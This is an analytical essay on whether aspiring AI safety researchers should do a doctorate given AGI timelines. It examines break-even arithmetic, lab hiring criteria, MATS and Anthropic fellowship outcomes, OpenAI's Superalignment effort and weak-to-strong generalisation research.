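One reader objected that this works if AI arrives in *approximately* ten years, but not necessarily if it arrives *within* ten years. A person who sees a 50% chance of AI arriving within a decade must allow for it arriving next year. Depending on how they spread their probabilities across the years, the reader said, they should start research as soon as possible. Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario. If a doctorate makes someone's research three times as good, it may be worth doing even if it halves the time they have left for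 research.

The table below shows the break-even multiplier for a five-year doctorate under three readings of "ten years". The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier calculation, and *c* is again the relative value of doctoral research.

| Meaning of "ten years" | Multiplier, *c* = 0 | Multiplier, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in exactly ten years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| AI is certain to arrive within ten years and equally likely at any time | 4.0 | 2.5 |
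| AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance every year | 1.4 | 1.2 |

A threefold gain from a doctorate is enough to justify it in every case except the one that requires a fourfold gain. In that case, someone who starts work at once can expect five years before AI arrives, while someone who takes a doctorate first can expect only a year and a quarter afterwards. The objector is therefore right that the wording matters. But one of the objector's own examples, a 50% chance of AI within ten years, requires a smaller gain than AI arriving in exactly ten years. This is because AI may come next year but may also take thirty years, and the better-trained researcher would benefit for all of that time.

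If advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year, a doctorate that triples the value of a person's later research breaks even at a median timeline of about three years when doctoral research is worthless, and about two years when it is worth half as much as direct work. Anyone who expects that large a gain should do a doctorate unless their timelines are extremely short.

The number three is much shakier than the arithmetic. The reader who suggested it called it plausible because research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of researchers or projects produces most of the value. This shows that researchers differ enormously, but they might differ because of talent or luck. It doesn't show how far five years of training would move one person up the distribution. A threefold gain is also harder to believe when the alternative is five years in a good job. (The reader who proposed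 it still thought people motivated by existential risk should generally avoid doctorates that don't contribute directly to alignment.)

Timelines may also explain less of people's reluctance than this exchange suggests. One commenter said almost everyone they knew who didn't want a doctorate had personal reasons, and mentioned timelines in brackets. They then listed common objections, including depression, low pay, inattentive supervisors and the effort of getting into a top programme. The list included life being short, but not AI timelines.

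### What employers ask for in 2026

DeepMind's old rule for research scientists no longer seems to apply across its safety work. Its *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), posted in June, required at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, and asked for two years of relevant experience and a background in frontier AI research and development. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) had the same educational minimum and asked for three years' experience.

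A doctorate is still the standard for other research posts at Google DeepMind. An undated advertisement for *Research Scientist, Alignment* asked for a doctorate in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) asked for the same, plus six years' experience and at least one scientific publication. Outside safety, *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI* (2026) asked for a doctorate or its equivalent, plus two years of leading a research agenda.

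Anthropic asks for the least formal education. In its 2026 job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, it accepted a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience, and told candidates they did not need formal credentials. The job offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year. An earlier version of the listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, had nearly the same educational requirement.

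OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment* said that a candidate might thrive with a doctorate or equivalent research experience. OpenAI's *Researcher* listing, for a role training models to be robust and safe, asked for a doctorate "or other degree" and at least four years' experience in AI safety.

None of these advertisements requires a doctorate. But "equivalent experience" may take as long to acquire as a doctorate, and the advertised minimum may be well below the record of the person who gets the job. Most of these posts also combine research with engineering or don't specify who will choose the research questions. The senior DeepMind posts come closest to Gleave's idea of a lead, and both list a doctorate first.

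Shah told Wiblin in a 2026 interview that he saw growing demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, though he thought conceptual ability and research taste still mattered. That shift favours people who go straight into engineering, whatever their timelines.

### Why counting degrees would not settle it

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety research leads by degree. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* comes closest, with a remark that in April 2022 the writer could name ten people without doctorates who were doing a lead's work and were clearly worth funding. (The writer was probably Shah, since most of the passage comes from his *FAQ*.) There is no matching figure for leads with doctorates, so the ten might have been half of all leads or a small minority. The writer also thought several of the ten might do much better work in five years'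 time if they took a doctorate instead of carrying on.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These examples show that a doctorate isn't necessary, but people who reach such posts without one are likely to be exceptional, so their careers are weak evidence of what a typical student should expect.

A full count of research leads with doctorates could overstate how much the degree helps, because universities were choosing people who had already shown they could do research. Rogers-Smith estimated that a student with a decent chance of entering one of the top twenty machine learning doctoral programs would already have a first-author workshop paper and be roughly third author on a paper at a major conference. Many of these students might have become leads without a doctorate.

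An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose 1,000 people want to become research leads. Of these, 200 are very able and have a 50% chance of succeeding, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. A doctorate does not change anyone's chance. Doctoral programs admit 160 of the very able people and 40 of the others.

| | People | Expected research leads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
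| Doctorate | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| No doctorate | 800 | 58 | 7% |

Most leads have doctorates, and people with doctorates are nearly six times as likely to become leads, even though the training did nothing. Gleave said that most people he had seen take doctorates under flawed supervisors turned out to be fine researchers. But he added that it was hard to know what would have happened otherwise, and that the admission process "might be doing a lot of work".

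Employers' rules also distort the count. When DeepMind required doctorates for research scientists, its research scientists would have had them even if the training was useless. Ambition could have a similar effect, because people who want to direct research are more likely to apply for doctorates.

A more informative study would follow people who were offered both a good doctorate and a safety research job, and compare those who took the doctorate with those who took the job. The two groups would at least have been similar enough to attract the same offers, though their reasons for choosing might still affect the result. Reviewers could judge their research ten years later without knowing who had a doctorate, but that would be too late to help a student with short timelines decide.

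## MATS, a research fellowship lasting months

MATS is the best-documented fast route into AI safety. Its fellows work on a research project with an experienced mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, and most then stay for several more months. MATS has surveyed its alumni repeatedly since 2024, so much more is known about them than about the doctoral students whom Open Philanthropy and FLI supported.

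### From about five participants to 631 alumni

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS as a trial in late 2021, with alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. According to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant ended the trial by explaining and expanding on an earlier piece of alignment research. Ryan Kidd, now co-director of MATS, took part in the trial. He recalled in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that it had about five participants and no open applications. MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and the fellowship also covers governance, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

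By April 2024 MATS had run five programmes for 213 scholars, according to a conference page that Longterm Wiki copied. Kidd counted 446 past fellows in January 2026, and MATS counted 631 alumni that August. MATS also began running three fellowships a year in 2026.

Open Philanthropy first gave MATS $195,000, when it was a two-month programme. It supported MATS again in April 2022, the same month it named what seems to have been its last class of doctoral fellows. These dates are the only evidence that short programmes had replaced doctoral fellowships. Open Philanthropy gave another $2,047,268 for the third cohort, with the stated purpose of providing talks, workshops and mentoring, and connecting people with alignment researchers in Berkeley.

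### Selection and support

MATS has become very hard to get into. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the final stage and 126 (5.7%) received an offer. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed, and mentors then chose from the best. For experimental research, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants had applied before. MATS was therefore not an available alternative to a doctorate for most applicants, at least in that round.

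Fellows get close supervision. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, twice the minimum that Gleave recommended for learning research taste. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and make progress on the project.

The pay is good by academic standards. For winter 2027 a fellow gets $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the 12 weeks, plus housing, travel and weekday meals. The extension pays $7,680 a month. Over a year that would be about $92,000, more than twice the $40,000 stipend that Open Philanthropy offered doctoral students in 2021. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Someone could easily prefer these terms to a doctorate without any opinion about when AGI will arrive.

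In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) explained that MATS kept its grants well below what the median scholar could earn in an industry internship, though substantially above academic pay. He wanted MATS to be less attractive to people who simply wanted a career in AI.

### What the organisers said about timelines

SERI's stated goal in 2021 was to get more people working on alignment theory. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) described the aim as helping aspiring researchers enter the field by pairing them with mentors and fostering an academic community in Berkeley. By 2026, MATS described its purpose as solving a talent bottleneck. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues) drew on 31 interviews with senior people in the field to keep the programme in line with what employers wanted.

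A shortage of researchers would be a reason to run MATS whether AI timelines are short or long. The connection to timelines came from a reader of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, not from the paper itself. The reader expected diminishing returns from adding more people to the same research directions, but thought it might still be worthwhile if timelines were short and the field needed usable research fast.

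Timelines do affect Kidd's thinking about strategy. In the 2026 interview he said MATS tends to go with forecasts from Metaculus and similar sources, and he gave mid-2033 as the median date for the AGI it was preparing for. The main test of AGI was whether a system could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out. He also cited a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, and argued for giving extra weight to the years before 2033 because an earlier arrival would probably be more dangerous. MATS still supports research that might take people decades, partly because AI may eventually be able to do it much faster.

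Kidd still said that many people should stay in academia and finish a PhD, and that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average. His 2023 decision rule had also left room for doctorates. An American doctorate started in autumn 2026 would typically end only about a year before his median date for AGI. So either he expects doctoral students to do useful work before they graduate, or he puts a lot of weight on the chance that AGI comes later than 2033.

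He also acknowledged that a moderate amount of retraining often wasn't enough to get a job. Safety teams at the companies and nonprofits were growing fast and had money to hire, he said, but their managers were already stretched and wanted people who could soon lead projects. In his view, people who start new research agendas have mostly come through doctorates, and the exceptions he named had spent years at MIRI, a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for much longer than most.

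### A longer fellowship

MATS has grown longer since 2022, mainly through its extension. When Kidd wrote in 2023, the main programme lasted about two months, and fellows could then apply for another four. In 2024 the main programme lasted 10 weeks, again with a possible four-month extension. In summer 2026 it lasted 12 weeks, and MATS expected about 75% of fellows to continue for another 6 to 12 months. The autumn 2026 programme went back to 10 weeks, but the winter 2027 one will last 12. A fellow who takes the longest extension now spends nearly 15 months at MATS, compared with about six in 2024.

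MATS introduced the original extension for research reasons. Kidd said in 2023 that it was sometimes hard to tell within two months who was promising. Fellows who stayed on in 2024 said that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. One called the extension the most valuable part of MATS, and many said it was often the only phase in which they produced work they could show an employer.

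MATS more than doubled its maximum length while forecasts of AGI generally moved closer between 2022 and 2026, and Kidd said it was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. If lost time were the main worry, the programme might have been expected to get shorter, so this is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that people can train quickly. At fifteen months, the fellowship is still much faster than an American doctorate, taking less than a quarter of the time, but it's about 40% of the length of a three-year European one.

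### What alumni reported

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 people (46%) answered. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable. Just over two-thirds had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

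MATS then followed up the 36 people who had taken its April–July 2024 extension, and heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were pursuing doctorates and 17%, or only three people, had no job. All 36 had already passed a further round of selection, in which MATS accepted 72% of the applicants for the extension.

Most of the extension fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do this and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a role unrelated to safety. Several had worried that the labs wanted three to five years of engineering experience, which a few months of research could not give them. Moving into academia seemed easier, and two people whose first choice was to start or continue a doctorate did so.

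About half of the alumni in each study did not answer, and people who are doing well are probably more likely to reply. The last column below, which is not from MATS, gives the lowest and highest possible shares of all alumni working on safety, assuming that either none or all of those who did not answer were working on it.

| Survey | Alumni covered | Answered | Working on safety, among those who answered | Possible share of all alumni |
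|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four programmes | about 157 | 72 | 78% | 36–90% |
| Spring 2024 extension | 36 | 18 | 61% (full-time) | 31–81% |

The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme. Still, the published percentages look much more precise than they are.

"Working on AI safety" is also a loose category. Independent research might mean a well-funded project with collaborators, or someone living on savings and writing forum posts while they look for a job. In the first survey, 39% of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations, so quite a few may not have had settled jobs. In the extension figures, eleven people were working full-time on safety, but only ten remain after excluding the four doctoral students, the three people without jobs and the one building skills in another industry. The figures are consistent only if MATS counted at least one doctoral student as working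 full-time on safety.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The analysis comes from MATS (2026), or at least from someone with access to its internal application records. It appears on an unsigned website, generated on 10 May, that recommends changes to how MATS selects fellows. According to the analysis, successful alumni were much more likely to respond, so the results can be treated as an upper bound.

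The employment figures are hard to use even as an upper bound. MATS gives the share working at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts in the text, but the share is never below 83% in its table. The table's rows, which cover 106 of the respondents, add up to about 95% at a safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, so at least about three-quarters of these people would have to be at both. Perhaps the survey counted the labs' safety teams under both headings, or perhaps the analysis coded some answers wrongly.

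The answers about how MATS had helped are more informative. Greater research or technical skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a reference from a mentor with 21. The analysis's claim that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials is true only if connections and credentials are counted together. The argument against doctorates depends on MATS making fellows more skilled. A better résumé can get a fellow a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, in which case the field gains very little.

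In January 2026, Kidd said that 80% of the 446 past fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though he included independent researchers living on grants. In August, MATS put the share at 75% of those who had graduated before 2026. The difference may reflect a change in who was counted rather than alumni leaving the field. Missing answers may affect these figures less than they affect the surveys, because MATS had begun to look up where each alumnus worked.

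An independent researcher did a similar analysis of 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. The researcher reported that the proportion who stayed in AI safety was similar to MATS's own figure. About 4.5% seemed to work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The researcher extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety without a formal definition, and described the results as a rough guide.

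The same dataset is more reliable on how many people do more than one fellowship. Across the nine programmes, 21.5% of fellows had done another fellowship before or after. Of MATS fellows, 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one after. At ERA, another fellowship in the dataset, 20.2% went on to a further one. These extra fellowships make the fast route longer, as do the months people spend applying and waiting between programmes. One reader thought this was fine, since some people will need three months to change careers and others six.

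### Degrees before and after MATS

MATS often supplements university training. In 2023 Kidd described the median scholar as a master's or doctoral student, and said only 10% were undergraduates. He added that the ideal applicant had done technical research, preferably at postgraduate level. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 10% had a doctorate, another 18% were working towards one, and almost half were students of some kind. By January 2026 about 15% of fellows had finished doctorates, while 20% did not yet have a bachelor's degree. The median age was 27, roughly the age of an American computer scientist halfway through a doctorate.

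The applicants had also become more academically qualified, at least until this year. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. (The analysis concludes the opposite, that applicants are becoming less formally qualified. Its table does show only 8% at doctoral level in summer 2026, but the percentages for that cohort add up to just 75%, so something probably changed in how MATS recorded education.)

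If many fellows arrive with research training, their later success can't show that a few months is enough to train a researcher. A fellow with a doctorate has had perhaps five years of training at a university and three months at MATS. Separate results for fellows who had never been to graduate school would be more useful, but the published surveys don't provide them.

Some fellows also go from MATS into a doctorate. Besides the four doctoral students among the 18 extension fellows, the 2024 survey included one person who had begun graduate school at Oxford while continuing research from MATS. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Kidd had already written that alumni who return to academia count as a success if they do more work relevant to alignment or gain skills that later lead to a safety job.

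Combining MATS with a doctorate makes sense because MATS provides the kind of internship and the time at a safety research hub that Gleave recommended to doctoral students. It also need not delay the doctorate. MATS will send offers for winter 2027 in early to mid-November, before the usual December deadlines for doctoral applications, and the main programme ends on 10 April, so someone could complete it and start a doctorate that autumn.

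Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research combined doctoral study with MATS, and one respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo is therefore one of the strongest examples in favor of the fellowship, though it gives little support for skipping a doctorate.

Some people also leave doctorates, at least temporarily. One respondent was about to join Anthropic and planned to pause their doctorate for the foreseeable future. Another said that leaving for a while to do something unrelated to their thesis had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. Nobody seems to have counted how many fellows started or gave up doctorates because of MATS.

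### What fellows would have done otherwise

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have been doing without it. The most common answer, given by 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% would have done independent alignment research with a mentor. A further 21% would have worked for a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. So at least 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway. MATS could improve or speed up their research, but their presence in the field months later does not show that MATS recruited them.

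In a 2024 survey, MATS alumni were asked about their publications, and 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is vague, so the figure is hard to interpret. One in ten said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. A few alumni thought they had lost something by taking part, including one who believed they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

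Kidd has argued that the realistic alternative to MATS is for a junior researcher to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That is a reasonable comparison for judging whether funders should pay for MATS, but a doctorate is a much stronger alternative, because a doctoral student normally has a supervisor and several years of income. Kidd also said that an independent analysis would be preferable to one by MATS.

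MATS already has the data to compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list, and at least one mentor had ranked each of them. Someone could check on both groups in 2028 and 2031, using public records so that the results didn't depend on who returned a survey. Some people on the list will get into a later cohort or another fellowship, which would make MATS's effect look smaller than it is.

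MATS's own analysis suggests that this comparison would be fairly clean. In three recent cohorts, what MATS knew about fellows from their applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. A programming test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relationship with the ratings. If the selectors can't predict very well who will succeed, the people just above and just below the line are unlikely to differ greatly in ability. (These figures cover only people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they would be across everyone who applied.)

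This would measure the effect of MATS, but not whether it trains people better than a doctorate does. Testing that would require following similar people who chose a doctorate, and most Americans who started one in autumn 2022, just after MATS's first open summer programme, have probably not finished yet. Researchers would also have to decide how to count fellows who did both.

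## Direct hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic

MATS trains people outside the frontier labs, but the labs also bring newcomers into safety research themselves. OpenAI set out to do this in 2023 with a four-year deadline, and Anthropic has run a fellowship since 2025.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

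OpenAI's forecast was less definite than its deadline. It wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", and gave no probability. It said it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose to prepare for superintelligence, a harder target than AGI. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it at large scale.

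The deadline expires in July 2027. Someone who started an American doctorate in autumn 2023 and took the median time would finish about two years after that, so the team could hardly wait for new students to graduate. But OpenAI never cited this when explaining whom it hired. It said that aligning superintelligence is "fundamentally a machine learning problem", so machine learning experts would be critical even if they had never worked on alignment. It invited people who had already succeeded in machine learning to switch to alignment, and advertised for research engineers and research scientists.

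This does not amount to advice to skip a doctorate. Many successful machine learning researchers have one, including Leike, who earned his at the Australian National University, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. An employer in a hurry has good reason to hire people who have already been trained elsewhere. Forethought later argued similarly that very short timelines favoured people who could start work immediately, which offers only limited reassurance to a new graduate.

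### Fast grants for graduate students

OpenAI also paid for research at universities. On 14 December 2023 it launched a $10 million grant programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic groups, nonprofits and individual researchers. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the closing date. Applications closed on 18 February, according to *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), a post on For Our Posterity by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped to set up the programme.

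OpenAI invited graduate students to apply for a one-year fellowship that provided a $75,000 stipend and another $75,000 for computing and other research costs. The stipend was nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had offered doctoral students in 2021. OpenAI told applicants it hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they could decide how to use it without going through their universities. It also planned to put them in touch with its researchers through a shared Slack workspace and office hours.

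OpenAI wrote in the grant announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the next ten years, which is still a short timeline, though slightly looser than July's forecast of "this decade". It nevertheless thought that graduate students could often make large contributions, and it tried to resolve two common complaints about doctorates, low pay and too little computing power. Students who won the fellowship could stay at university and start on alignment within months. In terms of the earlier break-even formula, OpenAI was trying to raise *c*, the value of a year of doctoral research relative to a year of direct work.

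However, OpenAI guaranteed the student fellowship for only one year, which is shorter than a doctorate, and said it hoped to continue if things went well. Open Philanthropy had offered up to five years.

### Collin Burns and weak-to-strong generalisation

Collin Burns left a doctorate at Berkeley to join OpenAI. Lawsen had cited his second-year paper as proof that doctoral students can do useful safety research, so Burns already had a research record when he left. His career is a better argument for starting a doctorate and leaving early than for never starting one. The move alone does not show that he was worried about timelines, since OpenAI could also offer him more money, more computing power and models that no university had.

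By December 2023 he was first author of the Superalignment team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. If a future model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, those judgements will be unreliable, and it is hard to know what the model will learn from them. To study this problem before it fully exists, the team replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a large one.

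The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is a score called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

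Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. If it copied the small model perfectly, mistakes included, the PGR would be 0.

There is reason to hope for more than 0, because a large model may have already learned how to do the task in its original training, so that the supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. The team tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

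| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
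| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the data without labels, though a large gap remained |

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method lets the student give a different answer from its supervisor's when it is confident, and the student did copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and no method worked on every task. Results were worst on the preference task, which most resembles how companies train their assistants. The team concluded that current training methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

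Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and warned that their experiment might be easier than the real problem in two ways. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, so it may imitate its supervisor more easily than the large models in the experiment did. The GPT-4 models had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

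The paper appeared five months after OpenAI announced the team, which is quick by academic standards. The work may have taken longer than that, because the team absorbed OpenAI's existing alignment group and could have started before the announcement. The paper also had ten primary authors, and a doctoral student would rarely have nine colleagues working full-time on the same project.

Other researchers took up the method quickly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least sixteen papers on the subject, covering image models, reasoning, debate between models and the mathematics of when the effect occurs. Much of the later work is about getting better results from poor labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, argues for the importance of working out whether the strong model can already answer correctly.

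It is less clear that the method will work where people most need it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested a newer version on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were closer in size. If that pattern holds, the gains would be smallest when the supervisor is far behind, as people would be with a superintelligence. (Larger strong models did make better use of their supervisors, which is more encouraging.)

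The later papers offer evidence both for and against leaving a university. Burns needed to be at OpenAI to run the experiment with GPT-4 and the company's private data about users' preferences. But he and his colleagues designed a test that works with any two models and released code for it. Others have since studied it with models small enough for an academic budget.

### The end of the Superalignment team

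Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year project. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". According to *The Breaking Point* (2025), an online article about his departure, he added that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within days and moved its members to other groups.

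The complaint about computing power has some independent support. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the figure, which could have meant an equal share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The second reading would have made the promise almost impossible to check before 2026. These sources were anonymous and may have shared Leike's grievances, but they agreed on the main point.

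More of the team left soon after its leaders. In August, a second article by Fortune (2024) listed Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. Including Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left within about eight months of its publication.

Leike and Burns do not seem to have lost much time. Leike announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same line of work. By January 2026, Anthropic listed Burns, who had not finished his doctorate, as a potential mentor for its fellowship. The paper and its code remained public, but Leike and Burns could not take OpenAI's unreleased models, its private data or whatever part of the 20% of compute they had been given.

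Both men had strong publication records, and a rival company wanted them. Someone hired straight from a bachelor's degree would have been more vulnerable. After ten months they might have had no first-author paper, no graduate degree and a new manager with different priorities. A doctoral student also has little to show after ten months, but usually has several more years of funding and can often keep the same topic. The fast grants were vulnerable too, because OpenAI had promised its decisions by mid-March, and a student who won a fellowship would have had only about two months of contact with the team before it broke up.

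The earlier break-even calculation leaves out this risk because it assumes that someone who goes straight to work keeps working without interruption. If they instead lose one of their first five years to a change of course, the multiplier that a doctorate needs to break even falls only slightly, from about 1.2 to 1.1. This assumes a ten-year median timeline and doctoral research worth half as much as direct work. Universities carry similar risks, since supervisors leave for industry and FLI has paused its fellowships. The risk would be decisive only if the interruption were much longer or the hire left the field altogether.

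OpenAI has continued to recruit alignment researchers directly, but Anthropic's programme has the longer public record of training newcomers with company researchers for a fixed period.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic introduced its fellowship as a pilot, with a first application deadline of 20 January 2025 and a start in March. The company planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months and pair them with its own researchers, though it would not formally employ them. The programme was mainly meant to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety. Each fellow received $2,100 a week and had a research budget of about $10,000 a month.

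Anthropic said that safety needed a broader pool of researchers, and that many talented people wanted to work on it but did not know how to enter the field. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and had found that supporting newcomers sped up its own safety research, whatever their earlier experience. It also wanted diverse perspectives. None of these reasons concerns when advanced AI will arrive. Anthropic says the fellowship is meant to "accelerate" safety research, but almost any funder could say this, so it is only weak evidence that the company is in a hurry.

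The programme had become shorter, better paid and much larger by 2026. For the cohorts starting that May and July, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months, with a possible extension. Applicants had to be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. In its announcement for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers.

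| | First round, 2025 | Cohorts of May and July 2026 | Cohort of January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Monthly research budget per fellow | about $10,000 | about $15,000 | about $15,000 |
| Fellows | 10–15 planned | | more than 200 since early 2025 |
| Research output | Aim of one paper each | More than 80% of past fellows "produced papers" | More than 65% have "published work" |
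| Jobs at Anthropic | No guarantee | More than 40% of past fellows received a full-time offer | More than 35% of past fellows joined |

All the figures for output and jobs come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the programme look attractive, and there seems to be no independent count. The later figures measure different things from the earlier ones, which may make the results appear to have got worse. A fellow can write a paper that nobody publishes, or receive an offer and turn it down. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. The percentages therefore don't show whether results really declined as the programme grew.

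If the 35% applied to 200 people, about 70 fellows would have joined Anthropic, though the true number may be somewhat lower because some of the 200 may still be in the programme. That makes the fellowship a far better route into Anthropic than MATS's 2024 extension seems to have been into any frontier lab. This is partly because the fellowship is also a long job interview, in which Anthropic watches candidates work for four months before deciding whether to hire them, so some of the 70 would probably have been hired without it. The figures also don't separate fellows who already had doctorates from those who did not, so they don't show how often four months was enough for someone with no research training.

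Fellows get less practice than doctoral students at choosing research questions. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor's help. This is an efficient way to produce a paper in four months, but for somebody who wants to become a research lead, it leaves out much of what Gleave thought a doctorate was for.

### A study by Anthropic fellows

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a study in which fellows tested whether Claude, the company's AI model, could find better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. Burns had worked on the same problem at OpenAI.

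Two human researchers set the baseline by spending seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods, using a weak model with about half a billion parameters and a strong one with about 4 billion. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

The study then used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a workspace for running experiments, a forum for sharing results with the other copies, and a server that scored its ideas. Each started with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

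The comparison is unequal. Claude spent 800 hours on the problem, while the two people spent 112 if they worked eight-hour days. The people were also refining known methods, while Claude could try any approach. And the copies of Claude could submit idea after idea to the scoring server, which makes it easy to find a method that happens to suit one pair of models and one dataset.

The fellows therefore tried Claude's two best methods on tasks Claude had not seen. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the top method to Claude Sonnet 4 using its real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the failure isn't conclusive, but the result shows that a near-perfect score on two small models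 does not guarantee that a method will help a large one.

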